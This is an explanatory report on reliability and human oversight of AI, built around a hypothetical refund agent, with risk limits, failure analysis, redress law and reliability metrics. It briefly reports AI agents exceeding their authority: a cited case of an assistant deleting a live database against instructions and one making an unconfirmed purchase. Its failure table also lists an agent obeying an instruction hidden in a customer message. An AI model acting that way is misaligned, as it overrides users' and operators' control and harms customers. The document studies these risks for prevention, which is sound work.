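# Reliability and human authentication as requirements for trustworthy AI

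## What the requirement says and where it comes from

Trustworthy AI is the usual name for a set of conditions that governments, companies and professional bodies want an AI system to meet before people depend on it. The lists differ in length and wording, but two conditions recur. The system should be reliable, meaning that it dependably performs its intended function over a stated period under stated conditions. People should also keep control of it, which in the strictest wording means that a human must authenticate what it does. The full requirement is that an AI system operate reliably, be free of risk, protect its users, comply with safety standards and act with human authentication.

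Those are five claims, and they need different evidence from different people. An invented example helps to keep them apart. A retailer gets 10,000 refund requests a month and gives them to an AI agent, that is, an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the returns policy, and then either sends the money or writes a refusal. The claims would require this of it:

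1. Reliable operation: the agent decides requests correctly month after month, for every kind of order the retailer has given it.
2. Freedom from risk: taken literally, the agent never sends money to the wrong person and never refuses a valid request.
3. User protection: customers do not lose money or privacy through the agent, and someone hears them out when they dispute a refusal.
4. Compliance with safety standards: the retailer can name the standards that apply to the agent and show evidence that it meets each one.
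5. Authentication by humans: an identified person with the authority to do so confirms that a refusal letter, a payment or the agent itself is fit for its stated use.

Few sources make all five claims together. The survey *Trustworthy AI* (2021) comes close, defining trustworthy AI as systems that bring people benefits "with no threat or risk of harm". It adds that they should put users' safety first, comply fully with laws and regulations, and keep the systems' autonomy under people's control. Smart Dubai's *AI Principles* state more briefly that AI systems will be "safe, secure and controllable by humans".

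Unlike the other requirements, freedom from risk is impossible to meet as written. In *Are You Worthy of My Trust?*, Dacon (2023) also defines trustworthy AI as "posing no risk of potential harm", but then accepts that some wrong predictions may be unavoidable and asks that the system indicate how likely they are. A system with a known error rate carries a known risk, so the definition excludes systems that the rest of the paper allows. The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) set an achievable standard, which is that AI systems "should not pose unreasonable safety risks" and that safety measures should be in proportion to the size of the risk. Someone still has to decide which risks are unreasonable, but people can make that judgment.

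### Accurate on average and still unreliable

Accuracy is the share of cases in a given set that a system gets right. Reliability also includes the conditions and the period for which that performance holds. Safety is about avoiding harm. An agent that passed every request to the retailer's staff would do customers little harm but be useless. An agent that paid every refund correctly but printed the customer's full card number in the confirmation email would be reliable at refunds and unsafe.

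Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system, including its specification, serves its intended purpose. If the retailer's specification gives every customer 30 days to return an item, and tests show that the agent applies this limit without error, verification succeeds. But if the law in one of the retailer's markets gives buyers of faulty goods longer, validation fails because the agent will consistently refuse valid requests.

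A hypothetical agent with invented numbers illustrates the difference between accuracy and reliability. In a normal month, the agent handles 98% of refund requests correctly. Most customers paid with a single card, and the agent gets 0.5% of those orders wrong. A few paid partly with a gift card, and it gets 38% of those wrong because it often refunds the whole sum to the bank card. In January, when people return their Christmas shopping, four times as many orders involve a gift card.

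| Orders | Normal month: requests | Normal month: wrong | January: requests | January: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single card | 9,600 | 48 | 8,400 | 42 |
| Part gift card | 400 | 152 | 1,600 | 608 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 650 |

Accuracy drops from 98% to 93.5%, and errors more than triple, although the agent hasn't changed. The 98% was correct, but it depended as much on the mix of orders as on the agent, which had always performed badly for customers with gift cards.

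Errors can also cluster in time. Another agent might reach the same 98% by getting nearly everything right for 29 days and then getting 200 requests wrong on the thirtieth, after someone changed the format of the orders database. Language models are known to be sensitive to such changes. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 measurement in which changes of format alone moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An effect that large is not typical, and the models are now old, but an average over one format would have hidden it.

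*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), which collected the views of people who design and develop AI systems, warns that focusing on accuracy in a narrow range of conditions raises the risk of unreliable operation in a wider one. It suggests explicitly limiting the operating conditions. Here the retailer would write down an operating envelope, meaning the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which it claims reliability, and would send gift-card orders to staff. The paper also notes that such limits may conflict with fairness. Excluding gift-card orders is perhaps harmless. If the agent handled requests in Polish badly, however, excluding Polish speakers would make the reliability claim true but might leave them with slower service than other customers.

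### What a person can authenticate

A person can authenticate an output, an action or a whole system. For the refund agent, an output could be a refusal letter, which a person authenticates by confirming that it states the facts and the policy correctly. An action could be sending €240 to a particular card, which a person authenticates by approving the payment. The whole system includes the agent's model, its instructions and its access to the payment software. Someone with the authority, such as the head of payments, authenticates the system by confirming that this version may decide refunds within its operating envelope.

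Approving one of these does not approve the others. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found fabricated authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft went to the court anyway. If his account is right, the check on the output worked, but the control on the action, filing the draft, failed.

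The same applies when moving from single decisions to the whole system. The head of payments signs once to approve the system, whereas a team that spent two minutes on each of the 10,000 decisions would need about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs. But that signature doesn't show that anyone looked at request number 7,312, and approved single-card refunds, no matter how many, give the head of payments no information about gift cards.

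The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), part of the state's policy on responsible use of AI, comes closest to an official definition of human authentication, which it calls "human review". A review counts once a responsible person confirms that the facts in the output are right, that it suits its intended use, and that they will answer for it. Oregon also accepts sampling as sufficient review for some repetitive processes, such as AI-assisted reading of scanned documents. This is sensible, but it reviews the process instead of each output. Somebody who checks 50 scans out of 5,000 learns something about how well the process works but hasn't confirmed that any particular one of the other 4,950 is right.

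The phrase "authentication by humans" is rare and has no agreed definition. Most documents use "oversight", "review" or "verification" instead. The Australian principles and the EU's guidelines use "oversight". Under new guidance for judges and tribunal members, reported by the UK immigration-law information service EIN, all AI outputs "must be independently verified before use". Air University's *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* proposes a standard notice that AI-generated text "has been verified as accurate by a human". In both cases, "verified" means a person has checked a piece of text, which is much narrower than an engineer's check of a system against a specification.

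In computer security, authentication is the established term for proving identity. A customer authenticates with a password before asking for a refund, and an employee authenticates with a passkey before opening the review screen. Both logins can succeed even when the refund is wrong. The employee's login shows who approved the refund, but human authentication in the sense of the requirement also needs that person to have the authority to approve it and some grounds for doing so.

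Another sense of "authentication", concerning the origin of media, has spread with deepfakes. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for distinguishing AI-generated media from content captured by cameras and microphones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups "authenticating content" with tracking its provenance. A workshop report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, treats authentication and provenance verification as the same thing, but confuses the term further by describing it as assessing the accuracy of content. In court, authentication is at issue when one party disputes that a photo or recording is genuine. NCSC's *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence* separates those disputes from cases where everyone agrees that AI made the exhibit.

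The phrase "human authentication" does not always refer to a person approving an AI system's work. In *Leading tech group offers guide for policymakers on authenticating AI-generated content*, Mitchell (2024) reports on advice from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, and the phrase appears in a list with watermarking, provenance and metadata auditing. Rascon, who covered the same guide for the news site MeriTalk, describes its subject as authenticating content from chatbots and from image and audio generators. Complying with a policy or contract that uses the phrase therefore depends on knowing which sense its drafters meant.

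### How the principle took shape

IEEE, the professional association for electrical and electronics engineers, took up the subject early. It released a first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* for public discussion in 2016 and a much longer edition in 2019. Under the first version's *General Principles*, AI systems must be "verifiably safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". "Verifiably" adds a further requirement, since a system could be safe without anyone being able to show it. IEEE also wanted investigators to be able to trace any harm to its root cause. Human approval of what a system does was not among the four principles, which were human benefit, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness. IEEE seems to have added it over the next three years. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compares 21 guidelines, and its table marks human oversight as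 a topic of the 2019 edition but not of the 2016 one.

On 8 April 2019 the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Pratesi and Straccia summarise the guidelines as requiring trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, each of which is necessary but not sufficient. The guidelines set out seven requirements. The first is human agency and oversight, and the second is technical robustness and safety, which includes accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026), the guidelines are the basis of the EU AI Act's approach to trustworthiness, and the Act's preamble mentions them by name.

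Australia followed on 7 November 2019 with eight voluntary AI principles. Under one of them, "Reliability and safety", AI systems should reliably operate in accordance with their intended purpose throughout their lifecycle. Human oversight falls under a separate principle, "Accountability". In October 2025 the Australian Government combined the eight principles and ten later guardrails into a simpler Guidance for AI Adoption, which has six practices.

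The United States took a risk management approach. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) lists "valid and reliable" among the characteristics the NIST framework emphasises. Human authentication again falls under a different part of the framework. When the State of Oregon mapped its review rules onto the NIST framework, it placed them under governance (roles, leadership accountability, arrangements for human oversight) and under the management of systems already in use.

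Most AI ethics guidelines include reliability as a principle. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 guidelines and policies from 37 countries and sorted their contents into 17 principles. Reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, which they counted as one principle, appeared in 78% of the documents. Among private corporations the figure was 87.5%. Corporations advocated this principle more than any other, perhaps because reliability also helps sell products. Governments most often called for transparency, and civil society groups for fairness.

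The 78% counts documents that mention any part of a four-word bundle, so the share that requires reliability in the engineering sense must be lower, and the review does not report it. Nearly two thirds of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, before language models were handling refunds. The researchers could read only five languages, and only 11 documents came from China. They found that 98% of the sample was soft law, which is not legally binding, and that only 2% offered practical tools for carrying out the principles. Although the count is good evidence that people agree on the word, it provides very little evidence that they agree on what would satisfy it.

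That review covers parts of human oversight under autonomy, accountability and auditability, but has no separate category for it. In an earlier comparison of 36 documents by Fjeld and colleagues, which Corrêa and colleagues summarise, 69% of the documents covered human control of technology and 81% covered safety and security.

### Why people pair the two demands

The two demands seem to appear together often mainly because each is popular. Of the 21 guidelines in Hagendorff's table, 15 discuss safety or cybersecurity, 12 discuss human oversight, control or auditing, and nine discuss both. Two unrelated topics with those frequencies would be expected to coincide in eight or nine documents (15 × 12 / 21 ≈ 8.6). This is a rough check and does not prove much, because the sample is small and the categories are broad. Establishing a real connection between the demands requires an argument, and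 there are two quite different ones.

On one view, human checks substitute for reliability that the system lacks. Liu and colleagues develop this view most fully. A model's ability comes partly from explicit knowledge, such as papers and manuals, which people can look up, and partly from implicit knowledge, the habits of reasoning it picked up from its training data. The available methods leave the implicit part unchecked. Retrieving documents shows what the sources contain but gives no assurance about how the model reasons from them. Asking a model to check itself measures its consistency, but its answers can be consistent and still wrong. Further training stores the knowledge in parameters that nobody can read. Liu and colleagues conclude that people must supply the missing assurance. They propose written records of the model's reasoning that people can inspect, correct and endorse, with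 each endorsement attributed, so that reliability builds up over time.

The diagnosis is more convincing than the cure because it is backed by measurements, for instance that specialised legal AI tools made things up in 17–34% of queries, whereas the cure is only a proposal. It depends on reviewers noticing bad reasoning, and the argument contains no reason to expect their catch rate, the share of the errors put before them that they detect and correct, to be high.

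Others hold milder forms of this view. Dacon lists a human in the loop among the contingency plans that a safe system should have, along with switching to a rule-based procedure. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the idea that more automation must mean less human control, and wants high levels of both for complex tasks that people understand poorly. For airbags and pacemakers, where no human has time to step in, he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. He allows that a design can run with less supervision once it has proved itself, in which case tested reliability substitutes for the human rather than the other way round.

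The rival view is that the human check assigns responsibility, and would do so even if the system were always right. Oregon's test for reviewers is whether they can honestly say "If this is wrong, it's on me", which they can say just as well about an output with no errors. The official frameworks also seem to support this view, judging by where they put human oversight. Australia has it under accountability, the EU group made it a requirement separate from robustness, and by Oregon's mapping NIST's version is largely a matter of governance. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* points out that the EU guidelines assume AI systems can themselves be objects of human trust, and that this assumption is far from trivial. Someone who rejects it and thinks only people can deserve trust will want a person to be responsible for every refund, however good the agent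 becomes.

The law can require both reliability and human authentication. Mackay, a communications consultant writing for the South African outlet IT-Online, explains that since 2 August 2026, companies covered by the EU AI Act that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. Text is exempt if it has had substantive human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Because the exemption requires both conditions, the drafters evidently did not think that either one implies the other.

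If the human check stands in for reliability, the retailer should spend its money on reviewers who have the time and information to find errors, and it can cut reviews as the agent improves. If the check assigns responsibility, the retailer needs a named person with real authority over the agent. That person stays in place even at one error in a million, though one approval of the whole system might then be enough. The retailer can achieve either aim without the other. Anonymous contractors might catch most of the bad refunds and leave nobody answerable for the rest, while a director who signs a monthly statement without opening a single case gives customers someone to blame but doesn't catch any bad refunds.

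## Defining failure, acceptable risk and user protection

Whether the retailer wants its reviewers to catch errors or to answer for them, it first has to decide what an error is. "Reliable and risk-free" gives a tester nothing to count. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, borrow the remedy from older branches of engineering, where a reliability claim has three parts: a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. For the refund agent, with invented figures, such a claim might read:

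> Based on three months of live requests, the June version of the agent, using the current payment software, pays the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 2,000 requests. This rate is for orders under €300 that the customer paid for with a single card and wrote about in English.

A tester can check that claim. Without a definition of failure, a refund of the right amount to a stranger could count as a success, and nobody would know that the figure left out gift cards if the claim had no envelope. The evidence applies to the June version. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence stays valid only while conditions remain materially the same, so the retailer has to record any new prompt, model, policy or tool and retest whatever the change affects. If it rewrites the agent's instructions every Friday, it must also retest every Friday, because its earlier results describe an agent it no longer uses.

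### What counts as a failure

Wrong results are the obvious failures, but the retailer needs a standard for what is right. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), uses a refund agent as a worked example. In that example, a correct decision depends on the customer's statutory rights, which differ between faulty goods and a change of mind, and on anything the retailer's own terms add, such as an extended returns period. A flat 30-day limit would fail validation here too.

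Pan and colleagues also count unacceptable processes as failures: policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. If the agent sends a customer the correct €40 but opens three other people's orders in the process, it has failed. For generative models, they also count a correct answer as a failure when the reasoning behind it is invalid. An agent might approve a valid refund under a returns rule that it made up, and the same rule could cost the next customer money. This part of the definition is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning can be invented after the fact. The retailer can log which files the agent opened and which tools it called, and those records are a firmer basis for defining failure than the agent's stated reasons.

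A justified refusal to decide counts as a success. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests, decides 9,200 correctly, gets 200 wrong and passes 600 to staff. Its success rate is 92% if every handover counts as a failure, but 96.5% if 450 of the handovers were justified, perhaps because the order record contained contradictory information, and count as successes. The other 150 were easy cases that the agent should have decided. These unnecessary handovers need a separate limit, because otherwise the agent could reach a perfect score by deciding nothing.

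An event that is easy to count can be a poor measure of the failure that matters. Pan and colleagues analyse 479 disengagements that four companies reported while testing self-driving cars in California. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, usually without a crash, and the count misses cases where a car behaved dangerously but nobody took over. Complaints to the retailer are similarly easy to count, but they leave out every customer who accepted a wrongful refusal and went away.

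### Setting a limit on the risk that remains

No definition of failure will reduce the number of failures to zero. The retailer could eliminate wrong payments by never paying anybody, but each valid refund it withheld would then be a failure. Switching the agent off wouldn't eliminate failures either, since employees also mistype account numbers. Engineers also can't foresee every way a system might fail. One developer interviewed for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* remarked that "there's only so much you can think ahead". The achievable requirement is a limit on residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place.

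Makers of medical devices have an established procedure for managing risk, the standard ISO 14971. The manufacturer identifies the hazards, estimates how probable and how severe the harm from each would be, and compares the estimates with acceptance criteria. It then adds controls, judges the residual risk of each hazard and of the whole device, and keeps collecting information after the device is on sale. Providers of high-risk AI systems have a comparable duty under the EU AI Act. ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there are three common rules for deciding.

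Acceptable risk can be defined as a fixed target rate of failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as a shutdown that closes a valve when pressure rises. IEC 61508 grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. For functions that operate only on demand, level 1 allows a dangerous failure in between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The paper gives level 4 as a probability below 1 in 100,000, which is the strict end of that range.

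These numbers don't transfer directly to refunds, because they concern dangerous or catastrophic failures and a late refund is neither. At 120,000 requests a year, one failure per billion requests would occur about once every 8,300 years, which no retailer could demonstrate and few customers would want to pay for. The structure of IEC 61508 is more useful than its numbers, because its levels apply to the protective function rather than the whole machine. Suppose the agent proposes the wrong payee in 1 of 200 requests, and simple software then compares the payee with the original payer and misses 1 mismatch in 100. Wrong payments fall to 1 in 20,000, or one every two months, without any improvement in the agent. Multiplying these rates is valid only if the software performs no worse on the cases that confuse the agent than on others.

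**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** is a standard for risk used by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work. HSE's *ALARP* explains it as weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The comparison deliberately favours safety. Under the court test that HSE quotes, an owner may refuse a safety measure only if there is "a gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk, and cost counts for less as the risk grows. Another HSE document, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, adds that any savings from the measure should be deducted from its cost.

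If a payee-confirmation service costs the retailer €6,000 a month, saves €1,000 of staff time and prevents €3,000 of harm, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the retailer would probably still have to buy it, because a net cost of €5,000 is hard to call grossly disproportionate to €3,000 of prevented harm. The quoted test gives no numerical threshold for "gross", and HSE is reviewing its inspectors' guidelines, which date from 2001. The rule was also made for workplaces, where an inspector can challenge the owner's calculations. A retailer that applies it to refunds has no inspector checking its calculations, and its customers bear much of the harm.

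Oniani, Hilsman and colleagues (2023) propose in *Adopting and expanding ethical principles for generative artificial intelligence* that generative AI in healthcare should be "at least as safe as human decision making alone". This rule is easy to explain to the public, but applying it requires knowing how often humans make errors. Suppose the retailer's staff handle 10,000 requests a month, paying the wrong person in 40 of them and wrongly disclosing personal data in 4. An agent that handles the same number with 50 wrong payments and 2 disclosures is worse on payments and better on privacy, so whether it passes depends on how the retailer weighs the two kinds of error.

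Equal averages can also hide differences in how errors are distributed. Oniani and colleagues note that an error in one system could do more harm than any single physician could, because many hospitals using that system would make the same error. Similarly, an agent that misunderstands the gift-card rules gets everyone's cases wrong, not just the ones a single employee would have handled.

The human baseline is a sensible minimum, but a retailer whose old team was careless shouldn't stop there. ALARP gives it a reason to keep improving. Fixed rates are best kept for failures that nobody can undo, where the retailer shouldn't be free to trade safety against cost whenever its budget tightens.

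### A failure analysis of the refund agent

To set limits for particular failures, the retailer needs a list of them, which failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can produce. A team goes through a system function by function and asks how each could fail, what would result, what might cause the failure, how anyone would notice it, and what would prevent or limit it. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI and provide a table of typical failure modes, causes, warning signals and controls.

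The team begins by listing what the refund agent does. It reads the message, finds the order, applies the policy, pays or refuses, and hands difficult cases to staff. For each of these the team then fills in a row or more:

| Function | How it fails | Effect | Possible cause | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message | Obeys an instruction hidden in it | Refund with no return | Model confuses customer text with commands | No return on record | Payment software demands a return record |
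| Find the order | Opens another customer's order | Stranger receives personal data | Two customers share a name | Name on order differs from account | Access only to the logged-in customer's orders |
| Apply the policy | Uses last year's rules | Customer loses a valid refund | Old file still in the database | Jump in refusals | One current, dated policy file |
| Pay | Sends money to the wrong person | Customer goes unpaid | New field names in payment software | Payee differs from payer | Refunds only to the original card |
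| Pay | Pays twice | Retailer loses money | Retry after a timeout | Two payments for one order | One payment per return |
| Hand over | Never passes on a dispute | Customer gives up | No stopping rule | Very long conversations | Transfer after a second objection |

Several of these causes lie outside the model. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current and a technician acts on it, although no single component appears to have failed. A team that examined only the model's answers would miss that the procedure was out of date. Pan and colleagues therefore look for failures at four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop (such as endless retries), its conduct (such as exceeding its authority), and the arrangements among several agents and the people governing them.

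That last level matters if the retailer adds a second agent to check the first. If the checker missed a tenth of errors and its mistakes were unrelated to the first agent's, it would cut 50 wrong payments to 5. But in experiments cited by Pan and colleagues, agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If both agents misread the same field, the checker might approve nearly all 50.

Once the rows are complete, the team ranks them, assigns the controls and estimates the remaining risk. It repeats the exercise whenever the agent, its tools or its policies change. In a traditional FMEA, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to get the ranking. A wrong payee might get 5 × 7 × 4 = 140, and a disclosure of personal data 9 × 3 × 5 = 135. The team would deal with the wrong payee first, although it rated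 disclosure as nearly twice as severe.

### Why the rarer failure may set the requirement

A similar problem arises when the team uses real units. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity when it happens. In the table below, which uses invented costs, the agent pays the wrong person in 1 of 200 requests and discloses personal data in 1 of 5,000. Most disclosures reveal one order to one stranger, but in 1 of 100 the agent attaches a file with thousands of customers' records.

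| | Wrong payee | Disclosure of personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in 10,000 requests | 50 | 2 |
| Usual cost of a case | €80 | €200 |
| Cost of the worst 1 in 100 | €80 | €100,000 |
| Average cost of a case | €80 | €1,198 |
| Expected cost a month | €4,000 | €2,396 |

Wrong payees have a higher expected cost than disclosures, but they cost about the same every month, and the retailer can correct each one by paying the right customer. Disclosures cost €400 in most months, but a single one can cost €100,000. At 24 disclosures a year, the chance of at least one such case is about 21%.

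The calculation also assumes that the retailer knows about the expensive cases. After a year, there is a 79% chance that it has seen none. In that case, it would take €200 as the average and put the risk at €400 a month, a tenth of the figure for wrong payees. Pan and colleagues consider it common for most of an agent's failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic. Some harms also have no sensible price, such as sending a customer's new address to a violent former partner.

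Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but may cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint. But their safety score is itself an average, with violations weighted at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. If wrong payees count as medium and disclosures as high, the refund agent scores 1 − (0.005 × 0.5 + 0.0002 × 1) = 0.9973. Eliminating every disclosure would raise that to only 0.9975. The score can't represent a leak of the whole customer file, because it counts the worst violation as only four times as bad as a minor one.

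The retailer should therefore set a separate limit for each class of severity. It might tolerate 1 wrong payee in 2,000 requests, 1 single-order disclosure in 100,000, and no bulk disclosures. The single-order limit is 20 times stricter than the agent's present rate, and confirming it would take a very large number of test requests. It would be better to meet the limit by design, by giving the agent no access to bulk exports or other customers' orders. Wrong payees happen 50 times a month and call for a better payee check. Disclosures happen only twice a month, but the need to prevent them determines how engineers build the system. If the orders contained no sensitive information, wrong payees would matter more.

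### What the retailer owes users when the agent fails

Setting a limit on residual risk means accepting that some customers will suffer a failure. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that safety depends on whether errors remain visible, contestable, containable and recoverable. Their paper is a perspective piece with no measurements of its own, but these four criteria are useful for judging the protection a company offers its customers.

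Containment starts with permissions, because telling an agent not to do something doesn't prevent it. Rabanser and colleagues cite press reports from 2025 that Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Kasneci and Kasneci want the model only to propose actions and separate software to authorise them, with stricter checks for riskier actions. Pan and colleagues advise describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access as if it were an untrusted account. With such limits, the refund agent couldn't change a customer's address or bank details, whatever anyone wrote to it.

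Spending caps limit the damage from errors that get through. At an average refund of €60, the agent pays out about €20,000 a day, so a daily cap of €40,000 would stop a runaway fault after about €20,000 in extra refunds. But the cap mostly protects the retailer. Wrongful refusals cost the retailer nothing immediately and never trigger a spending cap, so customers need their own safeguard, such as an automatic pause when the refusal rate doubles.

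Reversible actions give people time to correct mistakes. The retailer can cancel store credit but may struggle to recover money from a stranger's card, so a short delay before unusual payments is worthwhile. The delay shouldn't apply to every refund, since customers are waiting for their own money. A disclosure can't be reversed, which is another reason to control disclosures through permissions.

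When the agent or the order database stops working, requests should go to a staff queue, because automatic refusal harms customers and automatic payment invites fraud. A one-day outage would send staff about 333 requests. At ten minutes each, that is about 55 hours of work, or seven people for a day, and the fallback is safe only if the retailer has those people. The retailer should also test the off switch. A developer interviewed for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* raised the case of a drone pilot who flicks the disable switch and finds that the aircraft doesn't respond.

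Customers can contest an error only if they know about it. The CMA says that a business should disclose its use of an AI agent if dealing with AI instead of a person might affect people's decisions, and shouldn't exaggerate what the agent can do. After a refusal, the customer also needs the reason and a way to reach someone who can change the decision. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper published alongside the CMA's guidance, warns that opaque decisions are harder for consumers to understand and challenge. It also finds that escalation to humans is common where businesses already use agents for tasks such as refunds.

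### Redress and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The last protection is remedying the harm to the customer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, illustrates what that involves. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but it still didn't pay the difference.

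Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The link to the correct page didn't help Air Canada, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and tribunal fees. Of this, $650.88 was damages for the difference between the price paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges.

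The Air Canada case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because a small-claims tribunal decided it and the airline supplied neither the contract terms it relied on nor any information about the nature of its chatbot. The claim was also for negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care to be accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win on that point, leaving the customer to pay for an error the company had judged acceptable. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes a broader position, holding a business responsible for what its AI agent does as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A breach of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and orders to compensate customers.

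Neither source treats a low error rate as resolving an individual customer's complaint. If 1 refusal in 1,000 is wrong, the retailer may have met its target, but it still owes the wrongly refused customer a prompt refund. Moffatt waited 15 months from first applying to the decision, over a sum many people would have given up on. A promise to correct the agent's errors whether or not the retailer was negligent, with employees allowed to do so on the spot, protects customers better than a right to sue.

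### Who gets left outside the envelope

The retailer can provide all of these measures more easily if it narrows the operating envelope, but doing so makes the system less fair, as with the Polish speakers. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, one developer described restricting medical data to a single ethnic group to make it easier to build a system that works as intended. The developer explained that researchers remove variation to find a signal, and only later see whether it applies to other groups. If nobody does that later check, the system is reliable for one group and unavailable or untested for everyone else. Oniani and colleagues ask for clear patient criteria and also want AI not to worsen existing inequities in care, but they don't explain what to do when the two conflict.

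Suppose 600 of the refund agent's 10,000 monthly requests are in languages other than English. The agent gets 6% of these wrong and 1% of the rest, so it makes 36 + 94 = 130 errors. If the retailer sends the 600 to staff, who get 2% wrong, those customers face 12 errors instead of 36, and the agent's own error rate falls from 1.3% to 1%. But those customers wait longer for an answer, and the wait will grow if the retailer has cut staff because of the agent's success. *Agentic AI and consumers* suggests that agents could particularly help people who have little time or confidence to deal with companies, and some of those people will be among the customers waiting for staff.

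Excluding them can still be right, at least until the agent improves, because customers are usually better off waiting for a correct answer than getting a wrong one quickly. The retailer should report results for all 10,000 requests (106 errors, or 1.06%) alongside the figure for the envelope, and set a maximum wait for excluded customers. It should also give each group inside the envelope its own error limit. Under an overall limit of 1.5%, the agent could have kept all 600 requests and still met the limit, even with an error rate for non-English speakers six times that for everyone else.

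## Measuring reliability and how much testing a claim needs

The retailer must show that the agent stays within a separate limit for each class of severity and each group of customers, such as fewer than 1 wrong payee in 2,000 requests. It could start by running the agent once on a large set of old requests and counting the errors. This would measure the agent's accuracy on that set, but not show whether the agent would make the same errors on the same requests tomorrow, or whether a customer who worded a request differently would get a different decision.

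Rabanser and colleagues compared how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries treat reliability, and found four concerns that recur under different names: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure these concerns separately, using twelve metrics scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

### The four dimensions

Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it gets the same task again under the same conditions. To measure it, the retailer runs each test request several times and works out p, the share of runs in which the agent got that request right. Outcome consistency is the average over all requests of:

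(2p − 1)²

A request scores 1 if the agent always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if the agent gets it right half the time. Other consistency metrics compare the agent's actions, time and spending across runs. An agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on the next is hard to budget for, even if it issues the right refund both times.

Many researchers report a simpler figure, success on all of k runs, which is the average over all requests of:

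pᵏ

With k = 5, the metric estimates the share of requests the agent would get right five times in a row. Unlike outcome consistency, it gives no credit for failing every time.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The metric divides accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy and is capped at 1. If the agent gets 90% of requests right as customers wrote them and 81% when someone rewords them, its robustness to wording is 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.9. The same ratio measures robustness to technical faults, such as a payment system that times out, and to changes in the environment, such as a new date format in the orders database.

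Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence tells people when to expect an error. One part of it is calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often the agent is right. The tester sorts decisions into bands by confidence, finds the gap in each band between average confidence and actual accuracy, and weights each gap by the band's share of all decisions:

calibration = 1 − Σ (share of decisions in band) × |accuracy in band − confidence in band|

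Suppose the agent states 95% confidence on 8,000 requests and gets 90% of them right, and states 60% confidence on the other 2,000 and gets 70% right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so calibration is 1 − (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.94.

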